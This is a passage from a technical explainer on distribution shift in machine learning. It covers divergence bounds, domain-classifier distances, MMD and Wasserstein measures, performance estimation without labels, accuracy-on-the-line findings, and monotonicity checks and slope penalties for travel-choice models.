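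The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of errors on the two domains, $\epsilon_P(h)+\epsilon_Q(h)$, that a single classifier in the class can reach. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that it is zero if both domains have the same labelling rule and the class contains that rule.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong in the target domain, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_Q(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_Q(h^*)$ plus the rate at which they disagree there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the training domain by at most $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$. In the training domain they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\epsilon_P(h)+\epsilon_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

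If a classifier has an in-domain error of 0.05, the divergence is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.02, the target error is at most $0.05+0.3+0.02=0.37$. The classifier could be wrong on 4% of the new cases or on 36% and still satisfy this bound. The bound is loose because the 0.3 comes from the two classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between the domains, and the bound must hold even if those two are $h$ and $h^*$. Once the divergence passes 0.86, the bound exceeds 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

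The bound is even looser for the railway company. If the class contains two classifiers that agree on every recorded trip and disagree on every expensive one, as described earlier, the divergence is 2 and the bound permits any error rate up to 100%. The bound also limits only errors, so even when it is low, predictions can change irregularly with the fare.

A developer who has samples rather than full distributions must add a term for sampling error,

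$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $D$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. Ben-David and colleagues ran experiments on Amazon product reviews with linear classifiers of VC dimension 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each domain and 95% confidence, the term comes to about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. They acknowledge that they had far too little data for a meaningful number.

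### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

Searching all pairs of classifiers for the largest gap is impractical, but there is a cheap substitute. The company mixes equal numbers of old and new trips and labels each one by its origin. It trains a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the origin, and measures that classifier's error $e$ on the rest. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives the resulting distance, known as the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance, as

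$$\hat d=2(1-2e).$$

An error of 0.1 gives 1.6. An error of 0.5, which means the classifier is guessing, gives 0.

The samples of old and new trips should be the same size, because an imbalance can inflate the distance. With 10,000 old trips and 500 new ones, a classifier that labels every trip "old" has an error of only 4.8%, and the formula gives 1.8 even if the two sets are indistinguishable. The result also depends on the type of classifier, since a neural network may find differences that a linear classifier misses. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the distance obtained from a trained classifier is a lower bound on the divergence in their theorem, so using it there gives a rough indication, not a guarantee.

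The distance worked reasonably well as a relative measure on the Amazon reviews. Models trained on one type of product and tested on clothing tended to have higher error when the distance was greater. The distance also helps decide how long old data remain useful. In one illustration with values close to those in the experiments, according to the theory, it is better to ignore the old domain once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the new one, however many old examples there are.

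But the distance measures how easily a classifier can tell two domains apart, which can be quite different from how difficult the new domain is for a model. If scans from one hospital show a metal token, as in the earlier pneumonia example, the distance from another hospital can be close to 2, even though the token doesn't reduce the accuracy of a model that ignores it.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance

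Two other common measures need no trained classifier. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares inputs by a similarity function $k$, called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)],$$

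where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ from $Q$. It is zero if inputs from different domains are on average as similar as inputs from the same domain.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD detects any difference between two distributions, given enough data. With the linear kernel $k(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, it detects only a difference in averages, so it could not tell a route where everybody pays €10 from one where half pay €5 and half pay €15. The standard estimate compares every pair of examples, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of examples. The user must choose the Gaussian kernel's width $\sigma$, and a poor choice can hide a real difference.

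The Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work that turns one into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\gamma}\lVert x-z\rVert .$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing inputs from $P$ with inputs from $Q$. For a single input, such as the fare, and samples of equal size, we can sort both samples and average the differences between fares of equal rank. With several inputs, finding the best pairing exactly takes time that grows roughly with the cube of the sample size, though faster approximations exist. The distance also depends on units, because someone has to decide how many minutes of travel time count as much as one euro.

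The measures behave differently as the domains move apart. Suppose every recorded trip cost €10 and the new trips all cost the same higher amount.

| New fare | Domain-classifier distance | MMD (Gaussian, $\sigma=€10$) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €12 | 2 | 0.20 | €2 |
| €30 | 2 | 1.32 | €20 |
| €80 | 2 | 1.41 | €70 |

A classifier can separate the domains perfectly in all three cases, so the classifier-based distance is already at its maximum in the first. MMD distinguishes €12 from €30 but levels off near $\sqrt2$. Only the Wasserstein distance keeps growing. It is therefore the most informative of the three for a ReLU network whose output keeps rising or falling along a straight line, because the error can grow with every further euro. It is less informative for a network whose output settles at a constant.

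The Wasserstein distance also bounds the difference in loss between the two domains. Suppose that the model's expected loss at a given fare is the same function in both domains and changes by at most $L$ per euro. Then its average loss in the two domains differs by at most $L\cdot W(P,Q)$. If $L$ is half a percentage point, a distance of €20 can add at most 10 points. However, $L$ is hard to know at fares for which the company has no outcomes.

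### Equal inputs, different outcomes

All these distances are limited because they use only inputs. Suppose two routes have identical distributions of fares, travel times, driving costs and incomes, but employers pay for many of the trips on the second route, and 30% of its travellers choose differently from those with the same recorded inputs on the first. The domain-classifier distance, the MMD and the Wasserstein distance would all be zero, yet a model with a 5% error on the first route could have a 35% error on the second.

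Ben-David and colleagues' bound accounts for this only through $\lambda$. If the same inputs lead to different choices 30% of the time, any classifier must be wrong in one domain or the other in those cases, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.3. To estimate $\lambda$, the company would need to know what travellers on the new route actually chose. The researchers acknowledge that with enough target labels to estimate it accurately, nobody would need to adapt a model from the old domain. In their experiments they assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible, which is reasonable for product reviews, since "excellent" is praise whether the product is a book or a frying pan.

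### Splitting a drop in performance

With some labelled target data, even too little to train a new model, a developer can find out how much of a drop comes from concept shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two domains on the inputs they have in common. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ in the training and target domains, and let $S$ be a distribution over shared inputs. The change in average loss is then

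$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}} .$$

As an invented example, suppose the company has trips from an old route and a new one whose fares partly overlap.

| Fare | Share of old trips | Share of new trips | Error on old trips | Error on new trips |
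|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €10 | 50% | 0% | 5% | – |
| €10 to €20 | 50% | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| €20 to €40 | 0% | 50% | – | 40% |

The average error is 10% on the old route and 30% on the new one. The two routes share only fares between €10 and €20. Moving from all old trips to the old trips in that band raises the error from 10% to 15%, because these travellers are harder to predict. Switching to new trips in the same band raises it to 20%, an increase of five percentage points due to concept shift. Including the new trips above €20 raises it to 30%.

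Real data rarely fall into neat bands, so Cai and colleagues use $s(x)\propto p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the two input distributions. This gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. A domain classifier estimates the probability that each example came from each domain, and each example counts in proportion to its estimated probability of coming from the other domain. Methods of this kind need the domains to overlap. If recorded fares went up to €20 and new fares started at €40, no such method could separate concept shift from the effect of unfamiliar fares.

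The split is useful because its parts need different remedies. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. They first trained a model on data from West Virginia, without education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to concept shift. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In a second test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed the poor result on the general population to unfamiliar inputs. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on that population from 66% to 73%. In a third test, young people were only over-represented, and more of the drop came from familiar but harder cases. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers created these shifts themselves,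 so they knew the right diagnosis in advance.

They also examined a method that trains a network's features to be indistinguishable between domains (a later section covers such penalties). On satellite images, it reduced the loss from shifted features but increased the loss from concept shift, and the network did no better on new images than one trained the ordinary way. This result is consistent with the warning in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no classifier does well in both domains.

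Concept shift appears to be common in tabular data about people. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 172 pairs of training and target distributions from eight tabular datasets and found that concept shift was the most common kind. Most research on robust methods concentrates on covariate shift instead. Methods that train for the worst case among distributions near the training data did no better than ordinary training. The type of model and its settings mattered more.

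*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports a strong relationship, across 15 tasks, between the performance gap and the change in how common each outcome is. The two findings are compatible, because when an outcome becomes more common within every group of similar-looking cases, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed too. A two-way split would therefore count part of a label shift as concept shift. Neither result necessarily applies to photographs. The correct label for a photograph of a cow stays the same when the background is a beach, whereas a census table leaves out much of what determines whether somebody has a job.

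### Predicting performance without target labels

Developers often want to know how accurate a model will be on target data for which they have no labels. No method can estimate this accuracy without assuming something about how inputs relate to outcomes. On the two routes with identical inputs, the model's error might be 5% on one and 35% on the other. The unlabelled data would look the same, so any single estimate would be at least 15 points off for one of the routes.

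Most methods assume covariate shift and start from the model's own confidence. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), for example, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it on held-out data from the training domain equals the error rate there. It then estimates the error in the target domain as the share of predictions below the same threshold. This fails when a network is confidently wrong. The small ReLU network in the previous section predicted a 99% share for the train at five times the highest fare in its training data, so ATC would count its predictions there as almost certainly correct. Mishra and Liu (2025) write in *ODD* that such estimates often overstate performance, especially under large shifts, when reliable estimates matter most.

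In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) supplement the tested model's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on a very wide range of images and their captions. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to match the tested model's confidence, then average the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on each image. The closer the tested model's prediction is to this average, the more likely it is to be right. They score each prediction by its closeness and use a threshold chosen on labelled training-domain data to turn the scores into an estimated error rate.

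Over 18 test sets, these estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average. The next best method, which uses the same kind of transport calculation as the Wasserstein distance, was off by 6.72 points, so the gain is small. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the average error to 7.32 points. An average error of six or seven points is small enough to detect that a model's accuracy has collapsed, but too large to choose between a model with 80% accuracy and one with 83%.

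Mishra and Liu aim for an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. They build on a 2023 method by Rosenfeld and Garg, which trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on training-domain inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. If the true labels are at least as favourable to the model as the critic is, the target error is at most the in-domain error plus the difference between the two disagreement rates, plus a sampling term. Suppose the model's in-domain error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of training-domain inputs and 20% of target inputs. With 10,000 examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 2.7 points, so the limit is about 26%. The bound is tighter than Ben-David and colleagues' because it applies to one model rather than every classifier in a class.

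Where the two domains overlap, Rosenfeld and Garg's critic has to agree and disagree with the model on similar inputs. Mishra and Liu remove this conflict by giving little weight to disagreement on target inputs that a domain classifier labels as source inputs. On several real datasets, this gave tighter limits on the error that still held reliably. In practice, the limits also depend on both domains having the same labelling rule, so a large enough concept shift can push the true error above the limit.

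Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to do without target data of any kind. Their score compares a model's outputs on two radiographs of the same patient with its outputs on radiographs of two different patients:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference, same patient}}{\text{average squared difference, different patients}} .$$

A high score means the output depends more on the patient than on how the image was taken. Mahbub and Biswas computed the score for 44 chest X-ray models using only NIH images, then checked whether it ranked the models in the same order as their AUROC on four other collections. The table gives the rank correlations (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation), along with those for ATC and for each model's AUROC on NIH data.

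| Test collection | STAMP | NIH AUROC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.855 | 0.861 | 0.448 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.442 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.844 | 0.887 | 0.402 |
| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.229 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.380 |

STAMP ranks the models far better than ATC does, but ATC is meant to estimate one model's accuracy, not to rank many models by AUROC. In-domain AUROC is a more informative baseline, because every developer with labelled training data already has it, and it ranks the models slightly better than STAMP on average. STAMP still adds information, since it correlates at 0.536 with out-of-domain performance after adjustment for NIH AUROC and model size. On RSNA, computing STAMP from the pneumonia output alone raised the correlation from 0.311 to 0.663.

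The extra information was greater with ordinary photographs. For 27 ImageNet models, pairs of images from the same class replaced pairs from the same patient, and the correlations on five shifted test sets ranged from 0.905 to 0.984. They were still between 0.662 and 0.949 after adjustment for ImageNet accuracy. But the score only ranks models, so a hospital could use it to choose the most promising candidate and still not know whether that model is accurate enough to use.

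## Measuring errors and irregular responses on shifted data

A developer with labelled data from several domains can measure how well a model does in an unfamiliar one. The usual procedure is to train on all the domains but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every domain. The PACS dataset, for example, contains pictures of seven kinds of object, including dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles. In an experiment in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ordinary training averaged 62.2% accuracy on the held-out style. Accuracy was 93.2% on photographs, 66.0% on art, 51.8% on cartoons and 37.6% on sketches, so the average is a poor guide to performance on sketches. Some of the gap may not come from the shift, because sketches may be harder for any network. To find out, one would have to train a second network on sketches and test it on new sketches.

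Most research on domain generalisation uses two suites of such tests, DomainBed and WILDS. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed compared 14 training methods on seven image datasets under the same rules, and WILDS added ten datasets from real applications, such as satellite imagery and tissue slides.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across a set of groups, such as regions, hospitals or types of passenger. If a model is right on 90% of 900 commuter trips and 40% of 100 tourist trips, its average accuracy is 85% and its worst-group accuracy is 40%. Someone has to choose and label the groups in advance. The measure is also biased downwards when groups are small, because it selects the group whose measured accuracy is lowest, which may be low partly by chance. With ten groups of 100 trips and a true accuracy of 80% in all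 of them, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 74% on average.

### Accuracy on the line

Developers usually pick the model with the best in-domain score, which makes sense only if that model also does well elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's out-of-domain accuracy against its in-domain accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a rising straight line. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newer collection of the same kind, $R^2$ was 0.997. For satellite images it was 0.984, even though the test images came from later years and the score was the accuracy in the worst region. Models given more training data, longer training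 or different settings stayed on the same line.

The lines are straightest after a probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. If the line passes through zero on this scale with a slope of 0.7, a model with 90% in-domain accuracy gets about 82% out of domain, and one with 99% gets about 95%. Every model loses accuracy, but the ranking stays the same.

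Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. There are two equally common classes, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers, scattered with spread $\sigma$ around a mean $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The new domain multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the mean a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the accuracies in the two domains satisfy

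$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term on the right is the line, and the second is a classifier's deviation from it. If $\Delta$ is unrelated to $\theta$, the last fraction is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs, so all classifiers stay close to the line. But if $\Delta$ reverses a feature that some classifiers rely on more than others, those classifiers can fall far below it. Miller and colleagues point out that somebody who knows the tested models could choose $\Delta$ so that they no longer fall near the line.

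They also found exceptions. Networks that recognised tumours in tissue slides with 95% in-domain accuracy ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. For CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44.

A strong linear trend also helps little in choosing between models with nearly equal in-domain accuracy. The CIFAR-10 models had accuracies from about 10% to over 90%, whereas D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one network typically differed by about 0.1 percentage points in-domain. Over such a narrow range, small deviations from the line can outweigh the trend. This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' results on corrupted images, where they found no clear correlation.

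The line can be used to estimate a model's accuracy in a new domain that has no labels. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* studies the finding that the rate at which two models agree follows the same trend as their accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates in both domains, then use it to convert in-domain accuracy into an estimate for the new domain.

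### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* that better in-domain accuracy sometimes goes with worse out-of-domain accuracy on several real datasets. We would expect this if networks often relied on clues that fail elsewhere, so it is evidence against reading the earlier results as a sign that shortcuts rarely matter in practice.

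Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular test sets don't change the spurious correlations enough to hurt a model that uses them as shortcuts. The benefit of removing shortcuts then doesn't appear in the results, which could explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat on these benchmarks. For a test to be valid, the shift must make a model that uses only stable features do better in the new domain than one that also uses the shortcut.

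An invented example shows how this relates to the line. Suppose a network can recognise animals by shape with 80% accuracy in any domain. The background alone gives the right answer for 90% of the training-domain images and for a share $q$ of the new ones. A network that follows the background on a share $w$ of images and the shape on the rest has an accuracy of

$$0.8+0.1w\ \text{ in-domain},\qquad 0.8+(q-0.8)\,w\ \text{ out of domain}.$$

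If $q$ is 0.85, both accuracies rise with $w$, so the networks lie on a rising line and the one that relies most on the background is the most accurate in both domains. If $q$ is 0.3, out-of-domain accuracy falls as in-domain accuracy rises. Relying on the background therefore lowers accuracy in the new domain only if the background predicts the label less accurately there than the shape does. A drop from 90% to 85% is a real shift, but it is too small to meet this condition.

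Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Tests at a second hospital would not expose this if most of its collapsed-lung images also showed tubes. The tests would need enough images of untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis matters most.

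Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. They recommend that researchers prefer the datasets that don't, and stop averaging results across datasets. In the final version of their paper, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build future benchmarks.

A rising line is a reason to suspect a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is misspecified. Suppose $q$ is 0.3 and every network follows the background on 20% of images, but the networks differ in how well they recognise shapes. The background then lowers each network's accuracy by 12 percentage points out of domain, but the two accuracies still rise together. The argument holds only if the tested models differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. A benchmark without a rising line isn't necessarily valid either. *Accuracy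 on the wrong line* reports that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

### Subsets where better models do worse

A test set may contain some images on which a shortcut fails and many more on which it works. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for the first kind with a method they call OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. An optimiser then searched for a subset of a given size in which the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy was as low as possible. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or below. (Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme ones can't dominate it.)

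| Test data | Correlation on all examples | Size of subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |

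Only the chest X-ray subset clearly exceeds half the test set. The largest subset of the PACS sketches contained 6% of them. The rank correlation at hospital 5 is positive, so the inverse relation there probably depends on a few models with extreme scores.

Anyone who can choose among thousands of examples after seeing the results can find a subset with almost any pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing the subsets using 60% of the models, tuning the method on another 20%, and measuring the correlations in the table on the remaining 20%. For chest X-rays, the inverse relation also held, though more weakly, when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept a positive correlation. The result is therefore not just a coincidence among particular models.

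But the researchers did not test the selection on new examples. The correlations come from the same images that the optimiser chose, and a hospital cannot tell whether its next X-ray belongs to the subset without a description of that subset. Clinical records provided a partial description for the X-rays, showing that models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or a widened central chest. For ordinary photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the chosen images apart, but the results were inconsistent. For example, one suggestion for a collection of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people was "x-ray or radiographic".

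The size of a subset can also mislead. Imagine a test set of 1,000 images and two models:

- Both models classify 700 of the images correctly.
- On another 200, the better model gets all of them right and the weaker one gets 100.
- On the last 100, the better model gets 40 right and the weaker one 60.

The better model scores 94% overall, and the other model scores 86%. Without the middle group, 80% of the test set remains, and on this subset the better model scores 92.5% and the other scores 95%, although only 100 images cause the reversal. Finding such a subset with 77% of the X-ray data therefore doesn't mean that better models fail on most X-rays.

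Wrong labels could produce the same pattern without any shortcut. When a two-valued label is wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time matches it in only 5% of cases, while a model that is right 70% of the time matches it in 30%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation was usually near zero on the examples that most models got wrong. This is weak evidence, since examples that every model gets wrong cannot correlate with anything. Their results for models that match images with written descriptions are more persuasive. These models had no training on the task, and their correlations on the chosen subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Label errors should lower the scores of good models wherever they were trained, so this suggests that the other models learned something from the training data that caused the pattern.

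The preprint describes accuracy on the line as often an artefact of mixing different kinds of examples. The published abstract states more cautiously that it can be one, and the evidence supports this weaker claim. A stricter test would use half of the new domain's images to define a group in words, such as patients with pleural conditions, and then use the other half to check whether better models do worse on that group.

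### Strong and weak regularity

None of these measures would reveal that a model predicts more train passengers after a fare rise. To measure this, Feng and colleagues raise the cost $x_n$ of an option slightly for each individual $n$, leave everything else alone, and recompute the probability $P_n$ that the individual chooses it. Behavioural regularity is the share of individuals for whom the resulting slope is below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

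$$B=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left\{\frac{\Delta P_n}{\Delta x_n}<\varepsilon\right\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold for strong regularity is zero in theory, but Feng and colleagues set it slightly below zero so that rounding errors don't count as a response. The threshold for weak regularity is slightly above zero. Here are five invented travellers, with slopes in probability per euro and thresholds of −0.001 and 0.001.

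| Traveller | Slope | Passes strong test | Passes weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | yes | yes |
| 2 | −0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.0005 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.03 | no | no |
| Regularity | | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |

The average slope is −0.0059, so the model predicts that total demand falls by about 0.6 percentage points per euro. The law of demand therefore holds for the group as a whole, even though strong regularity is only 40%.

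The score depends on the units. If the company measures fares in cents, every slope becomes 100 times smaller. With the same thresholds, nobody passes the strong test and everybody passes the weak one, although the model hasn't changed. A regularity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the units.

Flat responses pass the weak test because their slope, zero, is below the small positive threshold. A flat response is reasonable for a traveller whose employer pays the fare, but a model that ignores fares would score 100% on weak regularity and 0% on strong. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern when they heavily penalised the size of slopes, whatever their direction. A network that reverts to predicting a constant in a new domain would also produce it.

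A model can even pass the weak test where its prediction is most absurd. In the small ReLU network described earlier, the predicted train share starts to rise at a fare of £3.50 and is above 99.9% at £30. The share can hardly rise further, so the slope there is only about 0.00003 per pound. A larger fare step would reveal the problem, since the network predicts a share of about 3% at £3.50.

The strong test has the opposite weakness, in that it can fail a model whose predicted demand falls at every fare. The logit called Model A earlier is such a model. At a €120 fare, it puts the train's share at 0.7% and its slope is about −0.0003, so it would fail a strong test with a threshold of −0.001. Such tiny probabilities are common far outside the training data, so a low score on the strong test there may mean only that the predicted probabilities are too small to fall much further.

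### Three checks from a 2026 audit

In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) audit choice models with three checks that need only a model's predictions.

The first check is for monotonicity. For every option in every test case, it raises the option's cost by 1% of its observed range and records whether the option's probability falls. An unchanged probability counts as a failure. The result is the same whether costs are in euros or cents, because the step is a share of the range and only the sign of the response matters. On this check, TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables of data, responded correctly to price in only 40.8% of test cases in a survey about wearable devices.

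The second check is the trade-off ratio, which reveals errors of size as well as direction. For time and money it is

$$\text{value of time}=\frac{\partial P/\partial\,\text{time}}{\partial P/\partial\,\text{cost}} .$$

Suppose a logit's train utility falls by 0.05 per euro and 0.75 per hour. At a train share of 30%, the probability falls by 0.0105 per euro and 0.1575 per hour. Dividing the time slope by the cost slope implies that travellers would pay €15 to save an hour. In a logit, this ratio is the same at every share because both slopes contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which cancels. A neural network can have the right sign on both slopes and still imply €400 an hour. The ratio becomes unstable when the probability barely responds to cost. With a cost slope of −0.0001, the same time slope would imply €1,575 an hour. For a feature that buyers want, willingness to pay is minus the ratio of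 the feature's slope to the cost slope. TabPFN implied that people would pay −$10.50 for useful functions on a wearable device, compared with $42.30 in the logit.

The third check is how much probability a model assigns to options that a person does not have, such as a rail line that doesn't serve their route. This should be zero, and it always is in a logit that divides probability among only the available options. In a Swiss travel survey, TabPFN assigned unavailable options 0.06% on average, and a similar network, Mitra, assigned them 0.2%. These small amounts are easy to remove by setting them to zero and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

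Wang and colleagues ran the audit on new choices and new people from the same surveys, not on a shifted domain. But the checks do not require outcome data, so a railway company could also run them on its expensive routes.

### Agreement with an assumption

Regularity measures how well a model agrees with an assumption about behaviour rather than with actual behaviour. Feng and colleagues describe it as consistency between the model and prior knowledge. A formula made up without any data, such as a train share of $1/(1+e^{\text{fare}})$, passes the monotonicity check at every fare and could still be wrong about every route. Conversely, if one traveller in ten really preferred expensive trains, a perfect model would score only about 90%. The trade-off ratio has a similar problem, because a ratio usually counts as implausible when it differs from a logit's, and the logit may be wrong too.

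A model that predicts well can also get a low score. Suppose fares are higher at rush hour, when the roads are jammed and more people take the train. If the data don't include the time of day, the share of travellers who take the train is higher at higher fares, and an accurate model will reproduce this pattern. It could usefully predict how full tomorrow's trains will be under the usual timetable and fares. But it would be wrong about the effect of raising fares, because a fare rise doesn't cause traffic jams. The regularity check tests the predicted effect of a fare rise, so the model rightly fails it. To test the assumption itself, the company would need data from an actual fare change, ideally one it made on some routes but not on similar ones.

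## Training a network to respond in the expected direction

A regularity check can find a wrong response only after training. To prevent wrong responses, a developer can penalise wrong slopes during training or build a network in which demand cannot rise with the fare.

### Penalising slopes with the wrong sign

Feng and colleagues compute, for every training trip, the slope of each option's probability with respect to each input. A mask $m_{id}$ is 1 if the slope of option $i$ with respect to input $d$ has the wrong sign, and 0 if the sign is right or nobody has a firm expectation. The sum-based penalty adds up the slopes that the mask leaves:

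$$R_{\text{sum}}(x_n)=\sum_{i,d} m_{id}\,\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial x_d}(x_n).$$

Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, summed over the trips. In their experiments, the researchers constrained only the effect of an option's cost or time on its own probability, because the expected direction of that effect is the least controversial.

The formula works only for slopes that should be negative. Suppose that the car's share should rise with the train fare, but the network has it falling by 0.02 per euro. The formula would add $-0.02$ to the loss and so reward the mistake. Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2025), in *Incorporating domain knowledge in deep neural networks for discrete choice models*, use a version that handles both directions,

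$$\max\!\Big(0,\,-\delta\,\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial x_d}\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is $+1$ if the probability should rise and $-1$ if it should fall. In the example it adds 0.02. They estimate each slope by raising the input by a fixed step, such as one minute, and recomputing the prediction, because exact derivatives in a deep network can be extremely large or small. The price is that a bump narrower than the step can escape the penalty.

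### Penalising every slope

The norm-based penalty is the sum of all the squared slopes, whatever their sign:

$$R_{\text{norm}}(x_n)=\sum_{i,d}\Big(\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial x_d}(x_n)\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose one traveller's probability of taking the train falls by 0.04 for each extra euro it costs, as it should, and another's rises by 0.01. The sum-based penalty is 0.01, all of it from the wrong response. The norm-based penalty is $0.0016+0.0001=0.0017$, and 94% of it comes from the correct response. Increasing $\lambda$ with the norm-based penalty therefore flattens right and wrong responses alike, which is why the travellers in Feng and colleagues' model barely reacted to cost.

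The table of all these slopes is called the Jacobian. Penalties on its size come from research on robustness, where small slopes are desirable because altering a few pixels of a photograph should not change its label. This reasoning does not carry over to fares, because travellers are expected to react when a fare changes.

Lipschitz constraints have the same limitation. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ per unit change in input. A developer can encourage a low limit by penalising steep slopes, or guarantee one by capping how much each layer can amplify its input. In the small train-fare network described earlier, the train's utility correctly falls by 1 per pound up to £3.50, then wrongly rises by 0.5 per pound. A limit of $L=0.5$ would rule out the correct fall of 1 per pound but still allow the incorrect rise.

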